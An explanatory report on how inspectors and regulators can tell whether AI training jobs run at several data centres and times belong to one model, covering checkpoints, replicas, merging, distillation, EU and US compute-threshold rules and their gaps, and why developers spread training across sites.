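# Telling whether training jobs at several data centres produced one AI model or several

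## What counts as one model when training is split into jobs

A developer usually trains a large AI model through many separate computing jobs, which run on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months, sometimes in several data centres and sometimes with long gaps in between. Most engineering work doesn't require deciding which jobs belong to the same model, but some laws and proposed international agreements do, because they attach duties to a model once the computing used to produce it passes a set amount. Suppose an inspector finds three jobs at three data centres, each below the limit but together above it. The developer has those duties only if the jobs produced one model rather than three.

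It is hard to say what the evidence should establish, because "one model" has no settled meaning. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They collected 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms, but only 43 of an AI model. The model definitions were sparse and often derivative, describing a model only as part of a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the layout of the calculation), while a system adds other components, such as an interface for inputs and outputs. This definition is a usable starting point for counting models because it ties each model to one particular set of trained parameters.

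### Weights, checkpoints and jobs

Those numbers are the model's weights, also called its parameters. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to predict the next token. Training begins with random weights. At each step the chips run a batch of text through the model (the forward pass), work out how each weight contributed to the error in the predictions (the backward pass), and adjust every weight slightly. From time to time the training program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that usually includes the state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into adjustments. Any suitable cluster that receives the checkpoint can continue training from that point.

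Developers divide training into pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, and post-training, which refines it with smaller, more specialised data sets or by rewarding good answers. The most common kind of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen data set. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same fundamental operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. The operations alone therefore do not show where one stage ends and the next begins.

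A training job is one continuous piece of training work submitted to one computing cluster. A training run is all the jobs that together produce one set of weights. Even a run at a single data centre normally consists of many jobs, because a new job can continue from a checkpoint, the training state that an earlier job saved. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta where the scheduling software may interrupt a job after two hours to make room for another and ends every job after seven days. Under that limit, a run of 100 days needs at least fifteen jobs even if nothing breaks. Failures also interrupt jobs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that on a cluster of 504 chips, each failure lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, plus 33 minutes to load the saved state again.

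### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For a dense model, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, a short formula gives the total:

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain the six. The forward pass costs about 2N operations per token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, and the backward pass costs about twice as much. They left out the work of relating each token to the others in the passage, which is comparatively small unless the passage is very long for the size of the model.

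One imaginary run will serve as the example from here on. The model has 200 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

An H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that peak, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a training run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 7,000 chips to finish in that time. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives 100 days as the typical length of a training run. If the run is split equally into three jobs, each uses 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and stays under a limit of 10^25, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, although the whole run uses 2.4 times that limit.

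The formula 6ND, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D), gives only an approximate total for training compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, N must count only the parameters active for one token. *Limite 1B* (2026) plots several models by 6ND but warns that the figures are estimates and cover different training stages for different models. Its figure for Limite itself leaves out reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Work that a cluster repeats after a failure also uses chip time but doesn't add to D. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, found no standard method for measuring a model's training compute, so two careful people can report different totals for the same run.

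### Several jobs, one model

The simplest arrangement is to run the jobs in sequence. In the example, the first job trains on 6.7 trillion tokens and saves a checkpoint, the next job loads it and trains on another 6.7 trillion, and the last job trains on the remaining tokens. The jobs never run at the same time, and months may pass between them. The only connection they need is the transfer of the checkpoint file.

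Jobs can also run in parallel. For example, three sites might each hold a replica, a full copy of the model, and train it on a different third of the data. The sites then combine their updates, typically by averaging, so that all the replicas continue from the same weights. Within one data centre, replicas traditionally do this after every step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer methods let replicas go as many as 500 steps between exchanges. Exchanging updates less often makes training across distant sites practical.

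Kryś and colleagues also separate two terms that policy writers often confuse. Distributed training uses physically distant pools of compute under one coordinating developer. Their examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5, though the distances between the data centres are not public. Engineers long used "distributed" more broadly, for any training on more than one chip, which now covers every large model. Decentralised training relies on hardware from many contributors with no central coordinator. They give INTELLECT-1, a model on the scale of 10 billion parameters, as an example, but note that no project had yet become fully decentralised. The difference matters to anyone trying to link jobs because a coordinating developer probably holds records of all the sites, whereas in a decentralised run perhaps nobody does.

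In the remaining arrangement, merging, the developer trains several models separately and combines their weights afterwards. The basic method is to take a weighted average of each pair of corresponding numbers, (1 − λ)θ + λθ′, where θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights and λ is the share given to θ′. *CertClaim* (2026) reports merges of this kind between two releases of Mistral AI's Devstral model, with λ at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Averaging makes sense mainly for models that descend from the same earlier model, because otherwise the numbers at the same position in the two files may play different roles.

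Merging models takes little compute. *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* (2024) describes a search for good mixes among checkpoints of a model with about 100 billion parameters. Fifty rounds of the search took at most a tenth of the compute of one round of post-training. The job that merges several models into one can therefore be far smaller than any of the jobs that trained them. Seferis and Fist mention a more ambitious variant, in which a developer trains the parts of a mixture-of-experts model independently and joins them with some final fine-tuning. They add that nobody knows whether this would work for the largest models.

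### Related jobs, several models

Training jobs can share much and still produce different models, as when a developer fine-tunes two models from one base. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the public model repository Hugging Face, treats a model as derived from another if it starts with the other's weights and then undergoes further training, merging or quantisation (storage of the weights at lower precision). Using the same architecture or code is not enough.

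When training branches, adding up the compute used for each model can count the same work more than once. Suppose the developer in the example spends 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on a common trunk, copies the checkpoint, and continues training in three directions with 0.4 × 10^25 FLOP each. If the developer releases all three results, there are three models, each trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Those figures add up to 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice what the chips performed, because the sum counts the trunk three times. If the developer instead merges the branches, there is one model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The jobs are identical in both cases until the merge, which takes little compute, so an observer could not tell the cases apart by measuring the jobs before then.

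A model can also learn from another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classes the result, the student, as a new and independent artefact. No weight passes from teacher to student. Computation does, in a sense, and *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) adds the teacher's share to the bill:

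C = 6 × N(student) × D + 2 × N(teacher) × D

The teacher uses two FLOP per parameter per token because it only runs forward. If the 200-billion-parameter model teaches a 20-billion-parameter student and both process 2 trillion tokens, training the student takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and running the teacher takes 8 × 10^23. More than three quarters of the job's compute therefore goes to running a model whose weights do not change.

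*SciCheck* (2026) notes that two runs with the same code, data and settings but different random starting weights end in different, equally valid parameters. Matching code, data and settings therefore do not show that two jobs produced the same model. Before a large run, researchers also test designs, algorithms and data sets on a smaller scale and discard most of the resulting weights. These tests may well use the same account, the same chips and much of the same code as the large run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that, for companies that rent out computing power, a customer's total use is an upper bound on any single piece of work and does not reveal how the customer divided it up. A customer who has used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP may have trained the example model, or three unrelated models with a third of the compute each.

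### Three meanings of "the same model"

People who call two jobs part of "the same model" may mean any of three things. Shared computation means that both jobs contributed computation to one set of weights. Shared lineage means that one job's weights descend from the other's, or that both descend from a common ancestor. A shared final product means that the results of both jobs reach users as one product under one name. All three hold for a simple sequence of jobs that ends in a release, but in other arrangements some can hold without the others.

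| Pair of jobs | Shared computation | Shared lineage | Shared final product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive jobs of one run | yes | yes | yes |
| Two parallel replicas of one run | yes | yes | yes |
| Two fine-tuning jobs on one base, released separately | no, though both inherit the base's | yes | no |
| Training of a teacher, then of its student | only through the teacher's outputs | no | no |
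| Same recipe, different random start | no | no | no |
| Two independent models behind one product name | no | no | yes |

Product names are the least reliable guide to what counts as one model. *CertClaim* cites a notice from the Chinese developer DeepSeek under which requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" temporarily went to a different release, V4.1-Flash, so the weights changed while the name stayed the same. Sun and colleagues propose a definition under which a service that can swap its weights in this way is a system, and the model is whichever set of weights is in use at the time.

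For a limit on training compute, the relation that matters is shared computation, meaning which jobs' arithmetic went into a model's weights. Lineage helps to identify these jobs, because one can trace the checkpoints back from the final weights and count each job once. But lineage alone can mislead. The two fine-tuned models in the table have closely related weights, yet the compute used to fine-tune one does not count towards the other's total. Attribution, the task of establishing that given training jobs belong to the same model, therefore requires more than showing that the jobs are related.

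### Honest records and deliberate splitting

The difficulty of attribution depends heavily on whether the developer wants it to succeed. A cooperative developer keeps records, and the problem is to add them up correctly. For example, *Thomson* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, breaks down the training compute by stage, from continued pre-training through two rounds of reinforcement learning, based on the hardware in use. The team estimated the larger version's utilisation from the smaller version: 85.0% with an uncertainty of 1.2 points for continued pre-training, but 35.0% with an uncertainty of 16.5 points for the first round of reinforcement learning. A separate table covers Snowdon-1.0-Large, the product of an earlier stage in the same model's history, so anyone totalling the compute behind Thomson has to know to include jobs under that name.

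An adversarial developer wants the jobs to look unrelated. Seferis and Fist define compute structuring as splitting or modifying computing work to avoid regulation. The term comes from finance, where "structuring" means breaking a large payment into smaller ones so that none triggers a report to the authorities. A developer might divide a training run among accounts or cloud companies, in sequence or in parallel, or make training resemble another kind of work.

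Some cases fall between the two. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a developer whose existing model is below a legal limit and who wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the limit. If the rule ignores fine-tuning, the developer might stay under the limit by heavily fine-tuning the old model instead, without hiding anything.

The way training is split into jobs is little evidence of intent, since an ordinary seven-day cap on job length also splits a run into pieces. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies ask large customers to declare the purpose of each piece of work and check the answers against technical measurements. They expect this checking to become harder once a customer has reason to disguise the work. Seferis and Fist set a limited goal for detection. They assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they would count detection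 as a success if evading it took three years or more, by which time the model would be well behind the leading ones.

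## How the law adds up the compute of several jobs

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26. Under all three laws, developers add up the compute themselves. Only the European rules include detailed instructions for calculating the total, so they best show how a regulator treats training split into several jobs.

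### What goes into the European total

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model is then classed as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the EU market, must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act gives only examples of what to add up: pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

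The Commission acknowledges that merging, distillation and similar techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it defines a model broadly. A model's life cycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Everything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, then does to the model counts as part of the same model, whether before or after release. A fine-tuned version released a year later is therefore still the same model, and the compute used for fine-tuning is added to the model's total. Under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, each new set of weights would instead be a new model.

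The European Commission generally wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used directly to change the weights, whether in pre-training, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also includes compute used to generate synthetic data (material that a model produces for use in training), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes many answers for a program to score. The compute used to write them presumably counts, although the Commission's instructions do not mention this case explicitly.

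The total excludes several kinds of work, including safety testing and research that helps only through what the researchers learn from it. The table compares the European rules with the much shorter Californian definition.

| Computing work | Counts in the EU? | Counts under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | yes | yes, as a modification |
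| Generating private synthetic data | yes, with rejected samples | not specified |
| Training the models that go into a merge | yes | not specified |
| Failed experiments | no | not specified |
| Training the teacher in distillation | no | not specified |
| Training a separate model to score answers | no | not specified |
| Modification by another company | separate test, at a third of the original compute | yes, but it is unclear who is responsible |

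In the earlier distillation example, if the teacher's outputs count as private synthetic data, the student's total is about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. This total excludes the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP that trained the teacher, which would put it over the threshold.

It is less clear whether the compute spent on discarded runs counts. If a developer trains three versions of a model from one checkpoint and keeps the best, the two rejected versions contribute nothing to the final weights, so they look like failed experiments, which do not count. But they also resemble samples that are generated as training data and then rejected, which do count. The first reading seems closer to the wording, since the rule on rejected samples is about generating training data, but a regulator could argue for the second.

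Developers may estimate the total from the size of the model and its data, with the formula 6ND, or from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not parameters), L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that peak it reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. Jobs at different sites can be added in the same way. For the example run, this method gives about the same total as 6ND, though the two can differ when a cluster repeats work after a failure.

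The European Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. One job of the example run, reported at 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a single job can fall on either side of the threshold within the permitted error.

### The example run in its three arrangements

The easiest case is three jobs run in sequence, each using 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The second and third continue the life cycle that the first began, so the total is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, even if months pass between jobs.

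The guidelines contain no special rule for replicas that train in parallel at different sites. Such a rule is hardly necessary, because each replica's compute contributes to updates of the same weights. The total is again 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, plus any extra compute that training across distant sites requires.

The guidelines expressly state that a provider that merges models must count the compute used to train the weights it combines. Merging three models trained with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP each, all below the threshold, can therefore produce one model well above it, even though the merge itself takes almost no compute. If the three models share an initial training run, it makes sense to count that run only once, but the guidelines do not explicitly address this.

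The law is less clear about branches that the developer never merges. A developer might train a trunk with 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP, then train three specialised models from it with another 0.15 × 10^25 FLOP each. The compute behind any one set of weights is 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But all three branches come from one pre-training run, so on the Commission's broad reading they are one model that has used 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines do not settle whether each branch's compute counts towards the others, and in this example the developer has extra duties only if it does.

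### When another company continues the training

The broad life cycle covers only work by the provider or on its behalf. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

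Suppose one company runs the first job in the example and sells the checkpoint to another company, which runs the second job. The second job is as large as the first, so the buyer becomes a provider. Because the buyer started from existing weights, it must add the seller's compute to its own. The total is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the buyer's model over the threshold.

The rules have a gap when the second job is smaller. If the buyer adds only 0.25 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than a third of the original 0.8 × 10^25, training the finished weights has taken 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total. But under the rough one-third test nobody has to notify the Commission, because the seller's model stayed below the threshold and the buyer does not count as a provider. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since it treats the one-third figure as indicative and assesses each case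 individually.

It can also be unclear which company modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If a consortium has a model developed for it, the coordinator is usually the provider. In decentralised training without a coordinator, it may be hard to find anyone who can add up the compute.

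### When the duty to notify begins

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, still requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because providers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the model's actual and expected compute throughout the model's life.

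For jobs that finish months apart, the date the duty to notify begins therefore depends on what the developer planned. A developer that intended from the outset to run all three jobs in the example has to notify at around the time it starts the first, although that job alone would never reach the threshold. If it planned only one job and later decided to continue, the duty begins when it can reasonably foresee that the total will pass 10^25 FLOP. That will normally be when it commits to the second job, and at the latest when the total passes the threshold, a quarter of the way through that job. If the developer had not planned to merge the models, the duty begins once it decides to combine them.

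To tell whether a notification came late, an inspector needs evidence of the developer's plans, such as budgets and chip reservations, as well as a measurement of the compute. If the European Commission discovers a model that a provider should have notified, it can designate the model as a systemic-risk model and fine the provider. The provider's other duties then date back to when the model met the legal condition. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but it must show this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

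### The American thresholds

California enacted its law in September 2025. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the law covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications. The duties fall on whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. The word "initiated" suggests that they can begin before the run has reached the threshold. Developers must mainly publish a written governance framework and report safety incidents. Unlike the European rules, the law does not require them to give notice of a compute total. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, from Latham & Watkins, describes as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the preceding year.

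The example run uses less than a quarter of the Californian limit however the developer arranges it. A run five times as large would have three jobs of 0.4 × 10^26 operations each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The law would count the full total if the jobs ran in sequence, because it counts training and later modifications together, and also if they ran as parallel replicas, because all of them would belong to the initial training.

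The law is less clear if the developer trains three models separately and merges them. The merge is a modification, but it takes almost no compute, so the merged model's total depends mainly on whether training the three original models counts as training the merged one. A court might well decide that it does, but the definition does not mention merging.

It is also hard to tell from the definition which company would be the frontier developer when one continues training another's model. If one developer trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and a second adds 0.2 × 10^26, the total passes the limit, but the first developer's model was below it and the second developer did less than a fifth of the training. Similar doubts probably arise under New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to bring it close to California's law.

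An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a more explicit rule for fine-tuning. As Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues describe in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, it would have covered any model made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Unlike the European test of one third, this compute threshold did not grow with the original model.

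President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in any government's rules. It imposed reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, but did not explain how to treat fine-tuning, synthetic data or merged models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Who checks the sum

None of these rules requires a developer to prove which jobs belong together. A European notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, but it does not have to list the jobs, the sites or the checkpoints that passed between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found the same reliance on self-reported figures in the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom. None had an independent technical way to confirm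 a reported total or to discover that a developer had split one training run across several reporting boundaries.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require measures such as recalling a model from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The providers' duties took effect a year before these enforcement powers, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

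The power to demand information is probably the most useful for attribution. Providers should already be documenting the assumptions behind their estimates, and the Commission can ask for those documents along with the records of individual jobs. But it first needs a reason to suspect that a job is missing from the total. The possible penalty is much smaller in California, where an amendment cut the maximum civil penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

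In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) distinguish verifying the compute of a declared run from making sure that no run has gone undeclared. For the first task, an inspector can compare an estimate based on hardware with one based on the model's size and data. For the second, they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Split training makes the two tasks hard to separate, because a developer can declare one job accurately and leave out two others that trained the same weights.

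### Compute as a first filter

The value of this counting depends on how well training compute indicates what a model can do. Erben and colleagues cite research showing that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and they consider compute the best indicator available before a model is in use. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Since large runs are expensive, a high threshold also exempts small companies and academic researchers. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds on similar grounds, but only as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

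Critics object that developers can make a model more capable without adding much to its training total. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute. A reasoning model can improve its answers by using more compute on each question, which counts as use of the model rather than training. The distilled student in the earlier example may have learned much from its teacher while its training total stayed at a tenth of the European threshold. Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that frequent updates make it harder to tell new models from modified ones.

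A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Ansari notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that once singled out a few models will soon cover many more. Erben and colleagues would therefore set thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, and would review them regularly. The Commission can adjust the European threshold, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

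These objections are convincing reasons not to rely on compute alone, but weaker reasons to stop using it, because the main alternative, testing what a model can do, is impossible until the model exists. Capability tests have one clear advantage when training is split. They are run on the finished weights, so the result does not depend on how many jobs produced them or where those jobs ran. The AI Act allows both methods. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer that hides the connection between its jobs might therefore still come under the stricter duties, though perhaps only after the model is in use.

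## Why one model is trained at several sites and at different times

An inspector may have little reason to be suspicious if one developer's jobs for a very large model ran at three data centres over eight months. Developers run short of electricity, space or chips at one location, and they train in stages that have to follow one another.

### What runs out at one location

Electricity is the limit developers and analysts mention most. In the United States, a request to connect a load of 200 MW or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. A developer can generate its own power while it waits, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. Utilities also hesitate to build lines for one very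 large customer, since they would bear the cost if demand for AI fell or the customer went bankrupt. Several smaller contracts in different regions are safer for them because replacement customers are easier to find.

Cooling uses part of a site's power. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Microsoft's largest training cluster at the time needed about 45% more power than its chips alone, for fans, cooling and other equipment, and that Google needed about 15% more. On a 100 MW connection, that would leave 69 MW for chips at Microsoft's cluster and 87 MW at Google's. The analysis also lists construction time, permits and regulation among the reasons training at a single site was reaching its limits.

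Microsoft gives a similar explanation for Fairwater, its new family of AI data centres. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company built its second Fairwater site so far from the first because the availability of land and power made it attractive, and by then necessary, to spread the work.

Developers also want to use chips they already have. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network that joins the Fairwater sites to earlier generations of the company's supercomputers. Combining sites can save a lot of time even on a much smaller run. The example run needs about 7,000 H100 chips for 100 days. A developer with 2,400 H100s at each of three sites could finish it in roughly 100 days using all three sites, but would need almost 300 days using one.

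Developers sometimes train one model at several sites because the data cannot be moved. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, three American national security laboratories, each hold data sets that they cannot easily share, and commercial models often answer questions about their work poorly. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* reports that the laboratories built a prototype by federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and shares only the resulting weights. After each phase of training, software averages the three laboratories' weights into a single model and sends it back for the next phase. The laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding before exchanging any weights, so in this case a document records that the jobs belong together.

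### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt case

Epoch AI worked out how far a developer could take training across several sites, using the example of a run that would draw 10 GW, more than the largest power station in the United States can supply. It calls this decentralised training, but by Kryś and colleagues' definitions it is distributed training.

The plan starts from 23 gas-fired power stations in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The developer builds a data centre near each station and connects the data centres with about 4,800 km of optical fibre. Together they hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips. Running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, the chips perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the example run. The imagined model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, and it trains on 2,000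 trillion tokens.

Each site processes its share of every batch, and then all the sites combine their updates before the next batch begins. Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million updates in a 100-day run, or one every 4.8 seconds. It allows a quarter of a second for each exchange. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would last only about five days longer.

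A signal needs only 24 milliseconds of the quarter-second to travel 4,800 km of fibre. Most of the time goes on transmitting the data. At 16 bits per parameter, the update is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), so neighbouring sites need a connection of 6 petabits per second. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

Such a network would still add less than 1% to the cost of construction. Epoch AI puts the fibre at about $290 million and the switches at $120 million, or $410 million in total. Building the data centres would cost about $90 billion, and filling them with chips another $150 billion.

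The weakest assumption is probably the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on much smaller runs. The largest batches used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the imagined run would need an update about every 0.27 seconds, and an exchange lasting 0.22 seconds would nearly double the training time if it could not overlap with the computation. A faster network would shorten the exchange, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would remain. Epoch AI also concedes that these power stations are unlikely to have so much spare capacity, and that getting permits for fibre across several states would be complicated.

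Even so, Epoch AI concludes that the plan is technically feasible. But each long link adds a point of failure and makes it harder to save checkpoints, schedule work and keep the sites synchronised. A single large site can also run any training method, including future ones that might need far more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to secure as much power as they can in one place and to link distant sites only when they have no other option, most likely for clusters above 10 GW. One campus under construction in Wyoming starts at 1.8 GW, and its builder, Crusoe, says the design can grow to 10 GW.

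### Why training also spreads over time

Even a model trained at one site goes through stages that must run one after another. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a typical sequence for a reasoning model. The team first pre-trained a base model on 30 trillion tokens. It then ran "mid-training" on another 3.55 trillion, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code, and extended the model's context (the amount of text it can take in at one time) to 256,000 tokens. Next, the team used reinforcement learning to produce three specialist models, one for scientific reasoning, one for programming and the use of tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. Finally, it combined their abilities in a single model.

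A model's legal status can depend on the later stages of training. The model has about 35 billion active parameters, so by the formula 6ND its pre-training and mid-training took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 70% of the European threshold of 10^25. Whether the total passes the threshold depends on how much compute the reinforcement learning used, including for all three specialists. An inspector who saw only the jobs that trained the base model would put the model below the threshold.

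Hardware failures break up each stage further. In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that most training software was so fragile that one failed chip could force a cluster of 100,000 to restart from a checkpoint. Slow chips can also lead to a restart. In one run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, chips that had gradually slowed down reduced the run from 40% to 30% of peak speed. The engineers removed them and restarted from a checkpoint.

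Google has found a way to avoid many of these restarts. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Google's software dropped the affected group of chips and continued on the rest after a pause of tens of seconds, whereas earlier software had waited ten minutes or more for replacements. One job can therefore continue while the set of machines running it changes. About 4.5% of the steps the chips computed were repeats or work that engineers later rolled back.

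New hardware gives developers another reason to move a run. With suitable software, they can load a checkpoint on chips of another generation or even from another manufacturer. The three national laboratories tested their training library on both Nvidia and AMD chips. Google now designs different chips for different stages, with the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for reinforcement learning and for running finished models (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026, *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*). A developer that uses both as intended will pre-train on one set of machines and do much of the reinforcement learning on another.

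Finally, developers return to old models because starting again takes more compute. Repeating the example run would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while continuing from its last checkpoint takes only what the new stage needs. Thomson, the model whose developer published its compute stage by stage, was trained in this way from Snowdon-1.0-Large. The national laboratories expect to do the same regularly. An official of the agency that funds their project says it will need to "consistently retrain" models on classified data. Months or years may separate such jobs even when the developer has nothing to hide.

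### Why reinforcement learning copes better with distance

When a model is pre-trained across several sites, each replica normally has to wait for the others' updates before it begins its next step. Part of reinforcement learning doesn't require this wait. Copies of the current model write many answers to a set of questions, and a program or another model scores them. A trainer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the copies receive the new weights. Since no answer depends on the others, the copies can write them at any number of sites without exchanging anything with each other.

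This is much easier because the sites exchange far less data. At 16 bits per parameter, an update for the 200-billion-parameter example model is 400 gigabytes, and in ordinary pre-training the sites exchange one at every step. An answer of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes of text, so 100,000 answers come to 4 gigabytes. The distant sites also need fresh weights, which are another 400 gigabytes each time, but they can keep generating answers with slightly outdated weights while the new copy arrives. Answers from weights that are too old are less useful for training, so a developer cannot put off the transfer indefinitely.

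Writing and scoring answers is easy to spread across sites, but the trainer still has to combine updates from all its chips at every step, which is a good reason to keep it at one site. Generating synthetic data is just as easy to spread out, since it also involves running a model many times. Epoch AI expects a 10 GW cluster to spend much of its compute on these two kinds of work in practice, and chose pure pre-training for its calculation as the hardest case.

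A distant site that only writes answers may therefore add to a model's European total without ever changing one of its weights.

### What developers have disclosed

Google has given the clearest confirmation that a finished model trained in more than one data centre. *Gemini* (2023) states that Gemini Ultra trained on large groups of Google's own chips in several data centres. The groups exchanged updates synchronously, so they all moved to the next step together. The Gemini Team describes the same basic method for Gemini 2.5, which trained on several pods of 8,960 chips each.

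Neither disclosure gives the number of data centres or the distance between them, so outsiders have tried to work them out. Epoch AI estimated Gemini 2.5's training compute from its release date and calculated that the run needed 2 to 20 pods. It suspects that these pods were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps on Google's campus at New Albany, Ohio. If so, the data centres may have formed a single site with a fast internal network. Patel and colleagues mapped a wider group of Google campuses around Council Bluffs, Iowa, three of them about 15 miles apart and another about 50 miles away. Their map shows where Google could link data centres for training, but not which model was trained there.

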